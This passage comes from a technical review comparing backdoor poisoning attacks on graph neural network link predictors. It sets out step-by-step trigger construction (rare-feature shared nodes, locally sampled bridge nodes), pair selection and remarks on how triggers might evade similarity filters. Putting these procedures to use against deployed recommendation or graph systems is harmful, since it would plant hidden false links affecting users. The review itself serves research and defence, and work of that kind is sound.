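| Cora | 81.25 / 2.82 | 83.22 / 4.65 | 99.41 / 9.92 | 92.56 / 1.08 | 85.25 / 2.49 | 88.34 / 4.19 |
| Cora_ML | 90.35 / 3.65 | 87.54 / 2.91 | 100.00 / 18.10 | 89.13 / 4.69 | 88.25 / 3.37 | 91.05 / 6.54 |
| Citeseer | 82.85 / 3.13 | 89.59 / 8.51 | 99.86 / 9.79 | 98.78 / 4.97 | 81.55 / 1.60 | 90.53 / 5.60 |
| Pubmed | 76.80 / 1.47 | 85.21 / 0.20 | 87.98 / 10.86 | 83.25 / 2.96 | 84.33 / 0.04 | 83.51 / 3.11 |
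| CS | 50.61 / 1.13 | 67.26 / 0.95 | 65.77 / 0.99 | 63.52 / 0.32 | 68.67 / 2.86 | 63.17 / 1.25 |

The paper reports an average ASR of 83.03% in its text and 83.32% in its table, both well above the averages for ERB and GTA. The average BPD given in the text is 4.14 points.

The graphs with a higher average ASR also have a higher average BPD, with CS lowest and Cora_ML highest on both. The most extreme case is Cora_ML with GIC, where the attack reached a perfect ASR but the AUC fell from 93.51% to about 75.4%. A user who measured accuracy on clean data would very likely notice this drop.

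A drop that large also makes the ASR hard to interpret. If poisoning leads the model to give high scores to many unlinked pairs, the AUC falls and the ASR rises, whether or not the trigger has any effect. Zheng and colleagues don't report how the backdoored model scores the target pairs without the trigger, so some of the 100% ASR may come from the model predicting too many links.

Link-Backdoor has the lowest average BPD of the five attacks compared, as its paper claims, but only narrowly. ERB averages 4.19 points, and the random trigger made of new nodes averages 4.27. The gap is wider when GIC is excluded. Over the other four models, Link-Backdoor averages 2.7 points, compared with 4.9 for ERB and 5.2 for the random trigger.

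Zheng and colleagues attribute the low BPD to the use of new nodes, which leaves existing features and links unchanged. But the attack also marks hundreds of unlinked pairs as linked, and these false labels could harm the model by themselves. That might explain why more poisoning didn't always raise the ASR. In the tests on VGAE and ARGA, the ASR peaked at a poisoning rate of around 5% to 10% on every graph except CS.

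### How much the gradients and the new nodes contribute

With existing nodes in place of new ones, Link-Backdoor's average ASR was 68.31%. Together with ERB and the random trigger, this gives a rough two-by-two comparison:

| Average ASR | Random trigger | Trigger fitted with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Existing nodes | 56.0% (ERB) | 68.3% |
| New nodes | 61.4% | 83.3% |

The comparison is inexact because an ERB trigger has a random number of links, whereas the random trigger with new nodes has as many as Link-Backdoor's. Still, gradient fitting seems to add about 12 points with existing nodes and 22 with new ones. On GAE, the fitted trigger did much better with new nodes than with existing ones.

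Fitting the trigger also helps much more on GIC than on the other four models. On GIC, the random trigger averages 35.8% and the fitted one 90.6%. On the other four, the averages are 67.8% and 81.5%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIC is so vulnerable because it gathers the triggered pairs into one cluster. Clustering may contribute, but it can't be enough on its own, because the random trigger does so badly on the same model.

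An appendix gives a theoretical argument for the attack by deriving the gradient of the training loss for each weight matrix. The trigger's links and features appear in this gradient, so the attacker can influence the weights. But the same is true of any training example, so the argument shows that backdoors are possible in principle without explaining why this trigger works better than a random one.

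### Are sparser graphs easier to attack?

The attack did worst on CS, and Zheng and colleagues infer that it works better on graphs with fewer links per node. The degree weights in a GCN could explain this. If all five trigger links are present, each new node's contribution to a target node has a weight of about 0.21 at Citeseer's average of 2.8 neighbours and about 0.14 at CS's average of 8.9.

The results fit this only loosely. Cora_ML has 5.7 neighbours per node, twice as many as Citeseer and more than Cora or Pubmed, yet it has the highest average ASR, so the paper's remark that Citeseer has the highest ASR is wrong on average. CS also has far more nodes than Cora, Cora_ML or Citeseer, more features than any of the other four graphs, and links that represent joint papers instead of citations. Five graphs are too few to tell which of these differences matters.

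The Physics graph is larger and denser than CS. Sun and colleagues list an ASR of 39.02% and a BPD of 0.78 for Link-Backdoor on Physics with GAE. They attribute the result to the original paper, though the preprint has no experiment on that graph. Wang and colleagues give 33.75% for GAE and between 35.34% and 55.63% for VGAE, ARGA and ARVGA. So the attack seems to weaken on large, dense graphs, but these results don't separate the effect of size from that of density.

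Wang and colleagues also list results for 16 combinations of graph and model that appear in the preprint. Their results are lower in 13 cases and average 74.9%, compared with 79.7% in the preprint. They write that they compare against the originally reported results, but their numbers differ and include standard deviations that the preprint lacks. If they did rerun the attack, its results reproduced fairly well. The standard deviations are mostly 3 to 4 points on the citation graphs and 5 to 6 on CS, so small differences between individual results in the preprint probably mean little.

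### Attacking a model the attacker can't inspect

For the black-box version, Zheng and colleagues fitted the trigger to a surrogate model and trained the target model on the poisoned data. They tried the five models as surrogates for one another. On average, the ASR was only 2.77 points lower than in the white-box attack.

Triggers fitted to a surrogate model sometimes worked better than triggers fitted to the target itself. With VGAE as the target on Cora_ML, fitting the triggers to GAE, ARGA and ARVGA instead raised the ASR by 1.86, 0.69 and 3.58 points, respectively. On GIC, triggers fitted to other models worked at least as well as GIC's own. One explanation in the paper is that GIC's clustering makes its gradients a poor guide for improving the trigger.

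A trigger fitted to a surrogate can't be updated as the target model's weights change, yet the loss is small, so refreshing the trigger on the target model during training apparently adds little to the white-box attack. An attacker who can only edit the data does almost as well as one with white-box access.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the transfer to good link predictors having similar predictive abilities. A narrower explanation would be that all five models have the same kind of encoder and decoder.

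They also tested two models of a very different kind, DeepWalk and node2vec. Both take random walks through the graph and, without using node features, learn similar vectors for nodes that occur close together on the walks. A small neural network then predicts links from the vectors.

| Model | Graph | ASR | AUC, clean model | AUC, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | Cora | 52.99% | 87.48% | 62.60% |
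| DeepWalk | Citeseer | 46.74% | 87.93% | 66.71% |
| DeepWalk | Pubmed | 43.36% | 86.75% | 74.06% |
| node2vec | Cora | 53.27% | 86.68% | 64.76% |
| node2vec | Citeseer | 44.89% | 85.11% | 74.43% |
| node2vec | Pubmed | 45.21% | 88.48% | 73.95% |

The ASR averages 47.74%, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the attack works on these models too. This seems too generous, because the AUC falls by 17.7 points on average, and on Cora the backdoored DeepWalk's AUC isn't far above the 50% of random guessing. Damage on this scale looks more like ordinary poisoning than a backdoor. DeepWalk and node2vec also learn a fixed vector for each node, so a trigger attached at test time has no effect until someone reruns the walks and the training. The paper doesn't describe how the experiment handled this.

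### Running time and attack budget

One trigger update took 0.44 seconds on Cora, 16.6 on Pubmed and 17.2 on CS, on a single consumer graphics card. The total time also includes training the model before and during the attack, and depends on the number of refreshes. The poisoning rate had little effect on the running time.

Zheng and colleagues also tried replacing the gradients with particle swarm optimisation, a search method that keeps many candidate solutions and repeatedly moves each one towards the best found so far. With 200 candidates and 50 iterations per round, it reached an average ASR of 79.5%. Link-Backdoor did better in 24 of the 25 combinations of graph and model, though often by a small margin. Its larger advantage was speed, since the particle swarm search took 19 seconds per update on Cora and 865 on CS. An attacker who had no gradients but could query a model for its predictions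 could get most of the same effect, given enough time.

Sun and colleagues object that Link-Backdoor needs a large attack budget and that its dense trigger is easy to detect. The objection about budget is fair for the main experiments, though Zheng and colleagues consider a poisoning rate of 3% sufficient. The trigger is probably easier to detect in some graphs than in others. When all five links are present, two new nodes are linked to each other and to both ends of the pair. Such tight groups are common in co-authorship graphs but should stand out more in a sparse citation graph.

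### Making links appear but not disappear

Link-Backdoor can only make the model predict a link that isn't there, so an attacker couldn't use it to hide a connection between two fraudulent accounts, for example. Zheng and colleagues state this limit, although their definition of a backdoor lets the attacker choose either a link or no link as the target prediction.

The loss function isn't the obstacle, since an attacker could replace the wanted value of 1 with 0 and reverse the signs. But a new node attached to both ends usually raises the score. To lower it, the trigger would have to push the two ends apart, for example with one new node on each side. If these shift the embeddings by $c$ and $-c$, the inner product becomes

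$$(z_u + c)\cdot(z_v - c) = z_u\cdot z_v + c\cdot(z_v - z_u) - \lVert c\rVert^2,$$

and the last term now works in the attacker's favour. If the link to be hidden is already in the graph, however, it also carries messages between the two nodes and pulls their embeddings together, so the trigger would have to overcome that as well.

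## One trigger node shared by all poisoned pairs

Sun and colleagues build their trigger without gradients. It is a single new node whose features they choose by counting, and they link that same node to both ends of every pair they poison. The results differ slightly between the paper's first version, from 2024, and its 2025 revision.

### Two ideas from other tasks

Single-node triggers already existed in node classification. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network*, leave a trained GCN exactly as it is and design one node that pushes any node it touches into a chosen class. They drop the ReLU from the model, which collapses its weight matrices into a single matrix with one column $\tilde{w}_c$ per class. For a target class $y$, they then give the trigger node the $q$ features with the lowest values in

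$$\delta_y = \sum_{c} (\tilde{w}_c - \tilde{w}_y),$$

which are the features that favour class $y$ most strongly over the others. This ranking doesn't depend on the node under attack, so one trigger serves for all of them. The ASR was close to 100% on two social networks and two citation graphs.

Because the attacker doesn't poison the model, this is an evasion attack with a reusable trigger. It shows how much one extra neighbour can change a clean GCN's predictions. But the method requires the model's weights, which a black-box attacker doesn't have, and a fixed direction for the target class, which doesn't exist in an inner-product decoder.

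The other idea is to build the trigger from something rare in the data. In *Motif-Backdoor*, a study of graph classification, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) used each of the eight connected patterns of three or four nodes as a trigger. They compared each pattern's ASR with how often it occurs in the data, and concluded that infrequent patterns make better triggers. Sun and colleagues apply this to features by giving their trigger node the rarest features in the graph. This is an analogy, since the motif experiments varied only the trigger's structure and did not deal with pairs of nodes.

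### Choosing the features and the pairs

The attack has four steps:

1. Count how many nodes have each feature. For feature $j$, the count is the column sum $\alpha_j = \lVert X_{:,j} \rVert_1$.
2. Take the $k$ features with the smallest counts, call this set $M_k$, and create a node $t$ with $x_{t,j} = 1$ if $j \in M_k$ and $x_{t,j} = 0$ otherwise. By default, $k$ is 1% of the number of features.
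3. Give every unlinked pair in the training data the score

$$\mathrm{NPS}(u,v) = \lVert x_u \rVert_1 + \lVert x_v \rVert_1,$$

which is the total number of features the two nodes have. Take the $q = pN$ pairs with the smallest scores, where $p$ is the poisoning rate and $N$ the number of nodes (other attacks count relative to links).

4. Link $t$ to both ends of each chosen pair, mark the pair as linked, and let the victim train on the result.

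To use the backdoor later, the attacker links $t$ to both ends of a new target pair.

The default $k$ is meant to keep the trigger node inconspicuous. According to Sun and colleagues, an average node in graphs such as Cora has about 1% of the possible features. At 1%, the trigger node has 14 features on Cora, 37 on Citeseer, 68 on CS and 84 on Physics.

Here is a small example with six nodes, five features, $k = 2$ and $q = 2$.

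| Node | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| e | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| f | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Count $\alpha_j$ | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | |

Features 3 and 5 are the rarest, so the trigger node gets the vector $(0,0,1,0,1)$. Each feature occurs once, but no existing node has both.

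The pair b–d has the lowest score, 2. The pairs b–f and d–f both score 3. Suppose b and f are already linked, which rules out b–f. The attacker then poisons b–d and d–f, which takes three trigger links (to b, d and f) and two false links (b–d and d–f). To make the model later predict a link between a and e, the attacker links the trigger node to both.

### Why rare features and sparse endpoints should help

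Sun and colleagues argue that rare features distinguish the trigger node from normal nodes, so the model can learn a strong association between the trigger node and the "linked" state.

Take a one-layer GCN with weight matrix $W$. Attaching $t$ adds the vector $x_t W/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_t}$ to $z_u$ and $x_t W/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_v \tilde{d}_t}$ to $z_v$. The inner product of these two shifts is

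$$\frac{\lVert x_t W \rVert^2}{\tilde{d}_t \sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_v}}.$$

This is the positive term $\lVert c \rVert^2$ from the earlier calculation, with the degree weights included. The attack works on arbitrary pairs if training can make $x_t W$ long enough for this term to dominate.

Suppose $u$ and $v$ each had three neighbours before the attack, so that $\tilde{d}_u = \tilde{d}_v = 5$ with the trigger attached. If the trigger node $t$ has no other neighbours, adding 4 to the inner product requires $\lVert x_t W \rVert^2 = 4 \times 3 \times 5 = 60$, so $x_t W$ must have a length of about 7.7. If $t$ is already linked to 54 other nodes, the squared length must be $4 \times 57 \times 5 = 1{,}140$, which is a length of about 34. Sharing the trigger node therefore makes the backdoor considerably harder for the model to learn.

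Rare features make the backdoor even easier to learn. The vector $x_t W$ is the sum of the rows of $W$ that belong to the trigger's features. If a word occurs in only one paper, training can lengthen that word's row while affecting only that paper, the trigger node and the nodes within message range of them. Lengthening the row of a common word would disturb embeddings all over the graph and reduce accuracy on real links. This would also explain why the attack does so little damage on clean data.

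Sparse endpoints are preferred for a similar reason. A node's own features also contribute to its embedding, and Sun and colleagues expect the model to have trouble distinguishing the trigger's features from those of a feature-rich node. When an endpoint has almost no features, the trigger is the most obvious explanation for the false label. However, the score ignores the features of the endpoints' neighbours, which also affect the embeddings. In a citation network, a paper with three recorded words would count as sparse even if it were linked to twenty papers with many recorded words.

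Sun and colleagues also want the poisoned nodes to form a complete graph, with every two of them linked. The same number of poisoned pairs then involves fewer nodes, and any two nodes attached to the trigger are linked in the training data. The score does not enforce a complete graph but tends toward one, because the pairs with the lowest totals mostly come from the same few sparse nodes.

### Results at a poisoning rate of 1%

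Sun and colleagues tested the attack on Cora, Citeseer, CS and Physics, with GAE, VGAE, ARGA and ARVGA as target models, and averaged the results over five runs. In the revised version, the ASR on Cora at a poisoning rate of 1% is 99.00% for GAE, 99.13% for VGAE, 97.53% for ARGA and 88.16% for ARVGA. The first version's values are within 1.3 points of these. The first version's results for all four graphs are below, with the ASR in percent followed by the BPD in percentage points. The number of pairs is calculated from the node counts.

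| Graph | Poisoned pairs | GAE | VGAE | ARGA | ARVGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 27 | 99.53 / 0.02 | 99.58 / −0.13 | 97.66 / −0.33 | 89.40 / −0.19 |
| Citeseer | 33 | 99.85 / 0.67 | 99.84 / 0.64 | 99.77 / 0.24 | 99.63 / 1.08 |
| CS | 183 | 97.89 / 0.04 | 97.97 / −0.62 | 98.22 / −0.06 | 96.44 / 0.09 |
| Physics | 345 | 99.59 / −0.25 | 99.48 / 0.37 | 98.62 / 0.02 | 97.45 / −0.27 |

The BPD averages 0.08 points, and seven of the 16 values are negative, so the differences look like ordinary variation between training runs.

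The 1% results are the safest to rely on. In the revised version, the CS rows for poisoning rates of 2% and 5% nearly repeat the Citeseer rows, which looks like a copying error. The first version has smaller errors. For example, it gives the ASR for the same setting, Physics with GAE, as 99.59% in one table and 99.86% in another. A later re-implementation in *Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction* reached lower ASRs, such as 87.73% on Cora and 64.67% on Physics with GAE.

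The shared node had a higher success rate on all 12 combinations of graph and model that Link-Backdoor's preprint also covers, averaging 98.0% against 78.8%. But Sun and colleagues copied Link-Backdoor's results instead of rerunning it, and the two papers count successes differently. Zheng and colleagues leave out pairs that the clean model already predicted to be linked, while Sun and colleagues count them as successes and don't report how many there were. This difference probably can't explain the gap on CS, which is at least 27 points for every model, but the one-point gap on Citeseer with ARGA is not evidence that the shared node works better.

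Sun and colleagues suggest that sparser graphs are more vulnerable, as Zheng and colleagues did for Link-Backdoor. Citeseer does have the highest average ASR in the table, 99.8%. But Physics, by far the densest graph, comes second with 98.8%, and Cora comes last with 96.5%. (Physics also has nearly 13 times as many poisoned pairs as Cora, since the poisoning rate is relative to the number of nodes.)

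### Fewer poisoned pairs and smaller triggers

The attack needs few poisoned pairs. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, which is about five pairs on Cora, the first version lists an ASR of 93.66% for GAE, 96.34% for VGAE, 90.88% for ARGA and 73.38% for ARVGA. At 5%, or about 135 pairs, all four exceed 99%.

Five false labels among several thousand true ones could be enough if the rows for rare features are as easy to change as the argument above implies. Alternatively, the added node might cause much of the effect even without poisoned training, and the experiments include no clean-model control to rule this out. The first explanation seems somewhat more likely, because training a clean model hardly changes the rows for features that almost no node has. Those rows stay close to their small random starting values, so a trigger node made of such features should have a weak effect on a clean model,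 though nobody has reported measuring it.

Varying the size of the trigger at a fixed poisoning rate of 1% gave a similar pattern. These are the first version's results for Cora:

| Features on the trigger node | GAE | VGAE | ARGA | ARVGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (about 3) | 96.28% | 97.24% | 82.57% | 65.81% |
| 0.5% (about 7) | 99.21% | 99.38% | 92.41% | 71.43% |
| 1% (about 14) | 99.53% | 99.58% | 97.66% | 89.40% |
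| 2% (about 29) | 99.68% | 99.71% | 99.04% | 96.53% |
| 5% (about 72) | 99.80% | 99.89% | 99.69% | 99.14% |

A three-word trigger is nearly enough against GAE and VGAE, while ARVGA takes about 30 words. On the other three graphs, the attack's success rate against ARVGA also goes from 71–73% with the smallest trigger to above 99% with the largest.

The lower learning rate used for ARGA and ARVGA, rather than their adversarial training, may explain why they appear better protected. Sun and colleagues trained all four models for 200 iterations with the Adam optimiser, using a learning rate of 0.01 for GAE and VGAE and 0.001 for ARGA and ARVGA. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate per step at most, so the rows of $W$ that make up the trigger's vector could grow only about a tenth as much in ARGA and ARVGA. A trigger with more features adds up more rows, which would compensate for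 the smaller steps. Training all four models at the same rate would test this explanation.

A bigger trigger also makes the trigger node more unusual, a drawback that BPD doesn't measure. At 5%, the trigger node has about five times as many features as an average node, and all of them are rare.

### What the comparison with random pairs tests

To check the scoring rule, Sun and colleagues also poisoned randomly chosen pairs. This lowered the ASR, most of all on the two larger graphs, CS and Physics. They attribute the rule's higher ASR to the sparse features of the pairs it selects.

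Random selection also changes how many neighbours the trigger node has. Random pairs rarely share a node, so 183 of them on CS give the trigger about 366 neighbours. Pairs chosen by score overlap, and in the extreme case all 183 could come from just 20 nodes, which can form 190 pairs. With 20 neighbours instead of 366, the trigger node would contribute about 4.0 times as much to each end of a new target pair. The same calculation gives a factor of 2.3 on Cora and 4.8 on Physics, so random selection weakens the trigger most on CS and Physics, the two graphs where it did worst.

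Random selection also makes training sample unintended triggered pairs as non-links more often, which works against the backdoor. If 85% of the links are used for training and the model draws an equal number of random non-links, each round would include about 7 such pairs per 100 poisoned pairs on Cora, 15 on CS and 24 on Physics.

The overlap between pairs might account for some or all of the difference. A fairer comparison would choose random pairs from a small set of nodes, so that the trigger has the same number of neighbours in both cases. Comparing rare features with random or common ones would also be useful, since the choice of features is the central idea of the attack and the random-pair test does not vary them.

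### Pairs the attacker didn't choose

The unintended pairs created by a shared trigger node also matter once the model is in use. If the 27 poisoned pairs on Cora have no nodes in common, the trigger node's 54 neighbours form $54 \times 53/2 = 1{,}431$ pairs, and the attacker intended to affect only 27 of them. If the backdoor responds to the shared trigger as reliably as the ASR suggests, the model should also predict links for most of the other 1,404, even when no one activates the backdoor. This is an inference from the design, and Sun and colleagues don't measure it.

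Each use of the backdoor creates more unintended pairs. If the trigger node has $m$ neighbours and the attacker attaches it to a new pair, each node in that pair shares the trigger with all $m$ earlier neighbours. This creates $2m$ unintended pairs for each intended one, or 108 when $m = 54$. On a social network, someone who wanted to be recommended to one particular stranger would also be recommended to 54 other people, and so would the stranger. Removing the trigger links after each use would stop the number of unintended pairs from growing, but eliminating the remaining ones would also require removing the trigger links in the training data.

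The attack creates fewer unintended pairs when the poisoned pairs share nodes. In the best case for the attacker, the 27 poisoned pairs come from eight nodes. Eight nodes form 28 pairs, so only one is unintended, and each later use of the trigger adds 16 more unintended pairs. How close the scoring rule gets to this depends on the graph and on how the attacker breaks ties between pairs with equal scores. Even in the best case, a defender may notice a node whose neighbours all seem to be linked to one another and which gains two more neighbours with every attack.

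The BPD wouldn't show any of this, because the clean test graph doesn't contain the trigger node that the 1,404 pairs share. Leaving the trigger in the graph would hardly help, because AUC compares true links with a random sample of non-links. Cora has about 3.66 million unlinked pairs, and a test set would include 543 of them, one for each link in the 10% set aside for testing. On average, that sample would contain 0.2 of the affected pairs. To find the effect, an experimenter would have to keep the trigger in place and score pairs of its neighbours.

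## A separate bridge node for each poisoned pair

When all poisoned pairs share one trigger node, that node gathers neighbours and activates the backdoor for pairs the attacker didn't choose. Its rare words also set it apart from the nodes it links to. In *Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction* (*Applied Sciences*, September 2025), Wang and colleagues try to avoid these problems by giving each poisoned pair its own new node, called a bridge node. The bridge node links only to the two nodes in the pair, and its features imitate those of the nodes around the pair.

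Because a bridge has only two neighbours, its degree weight doesn't shrink as the attacker poisons more pairs. In the earlier example of a node with three neighbours, the weight stays at 0.26 whether there are ten poisoned pairs or a thousand. However, the attacker has to add one bridge node for each poisoned pair and another each time they use the backdoor.

### Triggers that resemble their surroundings

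The idea of imitation comes from attacks on node classification. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) introduced the term "homophily unnoticeability" for injected nodes whose links look as if they could have formed naturally. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) then applied a similar idea to backdoors in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*. They first showed why it was needed by deleting the 10% of links that joined the least similar nodes in a large citation graph, which cut GTA's ASR from 94.8% to 1.4%.

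Their own attack, UGBA, generates a separate trigger for each target node. Every link inside the trigger, and the link attaching it to the target, must join nodes whose features meet a minimum cosine similarity. Wang and colleagues draw the bridge node's features at random, with probabilities that depend on how common each feature is nearby, and set no similarity threshold.

### Sampling the bridge node's features

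For a pair $u$ and $v$, the procedure is:

1. Collect the joint neighbourhood, which consists of $u$, $v$ and all their neighbours.
2. For each feature $l$, count the nodes in the joint neighbourhood that have it. Call this count $c_l$.
3. Take $\log(1+c_l)$, so that the most common features dominate less.
4. Divide by the largest of these logarithms.
5. If a feature occurs at all, raise its value to at least a fixed floor, 0.3 by default.
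6. Treat the result as a probability, and draw a 1 or a 0 for each feature independently.

As a formula, the probability is

$$P_l = \max\left(\frac{\log(1+c_l)}{\max_j \log(1+c_j)},\; \mathbb{1}[c_l>0]\cdot p_{\text{floor}}\right),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[c_l>0]$ is 1 if the feature occurs in the joint neighbourhood and 0 otherwise.

Wang and colleagues give an example with six features. The nodes $u$ and $v$ each have four neighbours and none in common, so their joint neighbourhood contains ten nodes, including $u$ and $v$. The second column below, added for comparison, shows the share of these ten nodes that have each feature.

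| Count | Share of nodes | $\log(1+c)$ | Divided by $\log 11$ | Probability with floor 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.398 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1.946 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.609 | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.386 | 0.578 | 0.578 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.289 | 0.300 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The bridge always gets the feature that all ten nodes have and never gets the one that none of them has. The floor affects only the feature with a count of 1, and its effect there is very small.

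### A bridge has more features than its neighbours

The probabilities in the example add up to 3.36, so the bridge has 3.36 features on average. The ten real nodes have 2.4.

The bridge's expected number of features is always at least the average for the nodes around it. The logarithm is concave, so $\log(1+c)/\log(1+c_{\max})$ is at least $c/c_{\max}$, and $c_{\max}$ can't exceed the number of nodes in the neighbourhood. Each feature's probability is therefore at least the share of nodes that have it, and adding these up over all features gives the result. The two values are equal only if all those nodes have identical features.

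In sparse text data the excess can be large. For example, eight papers might have 30 words each, with ten words that occur in four papers and 200 that occur in only one. A word that occurs once then has a probability of $\log 2/\log 5 \approx 0.43$, and the bridge gets about 96 words, roughly three times as many as any paper around it. Its cosine similarity to $u$ would be about 0.29, while random pairs of the papers average 0.07. A filter that deletes links between dissimilar nodes would keep the bridge's links, but a simple count of words per node might expose it. Wang and colleagues don't report how many features their bridges have.

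The ends of the pair may also look unusual. In *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between each node's features and the combined features of its neighbours in poisoned node-classification graphs. On Cora, clean nodes averaged 0.177. GTA's trigger nodes were easy to distinguish at −0.117, while UGBA's were much closer to clean nodes at 0.158. But the nodes that UGBA had poisoned averaged only 0.125, so even a trigger built to resemble its target made the target less similar to its neighbours. A bridge might do the same to $u$, since many of the bridge's words come from $v$'s side. Wang and colleagues offer embedding plots and two defence tests as evidence of stealth, but no measurements of this kind.

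### Why local features should raise the score

In a two-layer GCN, a bridge passes its own features to both ends of the pair and relays each end's features to the other. Suppose $u$ and $v$ each had three neighbours before the attack, and each of those neighbours has four neighbours. Without the ReLU, $u$'s embedding contains $u$'s own features with weight 0.23, the bridge's with 0.14 and $v$'s with 0.07. The bridge's features therefore count about twice as much as $v$'s.

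When a trigger shifts both embeddings by $c$, the inner product changes by $c\cdot(z_u+z_v)+\lVert c\rVert^2$, as calculated earlier. The rare-feature trigger of Sun and colleagues relies on $\lVert c\rVert^2$, but a bridge that resembles both ends also uses $c\cdot(z_u+z_v)$. If $c$ is roughly $k(z_u+z_v)$ with $k>0$, that term is roughly $k\lVert z_u+z_v\rVert^2$, which is never negative. This effect doesn't require a poisoned model. Attaching a bridge already changes most of a clean model's predictions, and poisoning adds only about 5 to 9 points to the ASR.

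A bridge node affects a pair less when the pair's embeddings point in nearly opposite directions, because $z_u+z_v$ is then short. The attack is designed to poison these pairs, which are also the ones a clean model scores lowest.

### Poisoning the pairs a clean model rules out

Wang and colleagues choose the pairs with a surrogate model, a GAE trained on the clean graph. The training set has equal numbers of links and non-links. They score the non-links with the surrogate and poison those with the lowest scores, giving each pair a bridge node and the label "linked". The method depends only on the ranking, so the surrogate doesn't need to produce accurate probabilities or share the target model's architecture.

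Wang and colleagues argue that learning to predict links between these pairs requires a model to reverse its most confident predictions. It should then learn a general rule to predict a link whenever a bridge is present, regardless of the rest of the graph. With easier pairs, the model could fit the false labels partly by using existing similarity between the two nodes.

However, choosing pairs with very low scores makes it harder for their bridges to imitate local features. These pairs tend to lie far apart and have different features, so each bridge has to combine features that rarely occur together. In a citation graph, a paper that cites work in two unrelated fields and mixes the words of both may be harder to explain than one that connects similar papers.

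### Results on five graphs

The experiments test the attack on GAE, VGAE, ARGA and ARVGA, using the Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed, CS and Physics datasets. All four models have a two-layer GCN with a 128-dimensional hidden layer and 64-dimensional embeddings, larger than in the earlier attack papers. Wang and colleagues used 85% of the links for training and averaged the results of ten runs with different random seeds. The poisoning rate was 1% of the training links.

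Each cell for a target model gives the ASR in percent, then the BPD in percentage points. The number of pairs and the means are calculated. The last column gives the mean ASR of Sun and colleagues' shared trigger node, as re-implemented by Wang and colleagues.

| Graph | Poisoned pairs | GAE | VGAE | ARGA | ARVGA | Mean | Shared node, mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 46 | 91.27 / 1.28 | 93.91 / 1.04 | 92.73 / 0.84 | 92.92 / 0.54 | 92.71 / 0.93 | 90.35 |
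| Citeseer | 40 | 93.12 / 0.93 | 94.23 / 1.01 | 92.91 / 1.63 | 92.34 / 0.71 | 93.15 / 1.07 | 91.60 |
| Pubmed | 377 | 93.62 / 0.42 | 92.25 / 0.23 | 91.13 / −0.37 | 90.79 / 0.33 | 91.95 / 0.15 | 90.15 |
| CS | 696 | 81.57 / −0.23 | 82.08 / 0.37 | 81.14 / 1.25 | 87.62 / 0.52 | 83.10 / 0.48 | 77.17 |
| Physics | 2,108 | 78.61 / 0.49 | 79.26 / 0.58 | 77.46 / 0.22 | 77.94 / 0.87 | 78.32 / 0.54 | 66.74 |

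The bridge attack had the highest ASR in all 20 combinations of graph and model. It averaged 87.8%, compared with 83.2% for the shared node, 68.2% for Link-Backdoor, 48.5% for GTA and 46.4% for ERB. The BPD was about the same for the bridge and the shared node, averaging 0.63 and 0.65 points.

The mean ASR falls steadily as graphs get denser, from Citeseer with 2.8 neighbours per node to Physics with 14.4. Degree weights could explain this, since a bridge contributes to an average node with a weight of about 0.26 on Citeseer and 0.14 on Physics. The number of nodes fits the ASR slightly less well than density does, because Pubmed has more nodes than CS but a higher ASR.

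Wang and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.2% to 1.4%. The ASR rose quickly up to about 0.6% and then levelled off.

### How much better is it than a shared node?

On the three citation graphs, the bridge leads the shared node by only 1.9 points on average. It leads by 5.9 points on CS and 11.6 on Physics, but there are reasons to doubt that these larger gaps reflect a better trigger.

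The "1%" may mean a different number of poisoned pairs in each attack. Sun and colleagues take 1% of the number of nodes, which gives 345 pairs on Physics, about a sixth of the 2,108 in the bridge attack. On Citeseer the counts are close, at 33 and 40. Wang and colleagues say they kept the baselines' default settings. If they also kept this definition, the shared-node attack had the fewest poisoned pairs relative to the bridge attack on the graphs where it did worst.

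The other is the choice of pairs. Wang and colleagues describe the shared node's pairs as randomly selected in their comparison of the attacks, but Sun and colleagues choose pairs with few features. If the re-implementation used random pairs, it omitted a step that had helped most on CS and Physics.

Sun and colleagues report much higher results for their own attack than the re-implementation reached. In their revised version, its ASR on Physics with GAE is 99.94%, compared with 78.61% for the bridge attack. The papers also use different model sizes and stopping rules, so these figures don't show which attack is stronger. A fair test would run both attacks as designed, on the same model and with the same number of poisoned pairs. It would also count the nodes each attack adds. On Physics, the bridge attack adds 2,108, about 6% of the number of nodes in the original graph, while the shared-node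 attack adds one.

### Local words or simply more words?

To test the feature sampling, Wang and colleagues gave each bridge random features instead. On Citeseer, the ASR fell by 10.4 points on average, to between 82.2% and 83.1% depending on the model, so most of the attack's success doesn't depend on imitation.

It's also unclear how much of the 10.4 points comes from local features. The random bridges had as many features as an average node in the graph, while sampled bridges generally have more than the average node around them, so the comparison changes both which features the bridge has and how many. A better control would give the random bridge as many features as the sampled one, or features sampled around a different pair.

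Another experiment varied the floor, again on Citeseer and with GAE as the target model:

| Floor | ASR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 91.50% | 2.83 |
| 0.15 | 92.15% | 2.71 |
| 0.20 | 92.56% | 2.44 |
| 0.25 | 93.01% | 2.36 |
| 0.30 | 93.12% | 2.05 |
| 0.35 | 93.34% | 1.98 |
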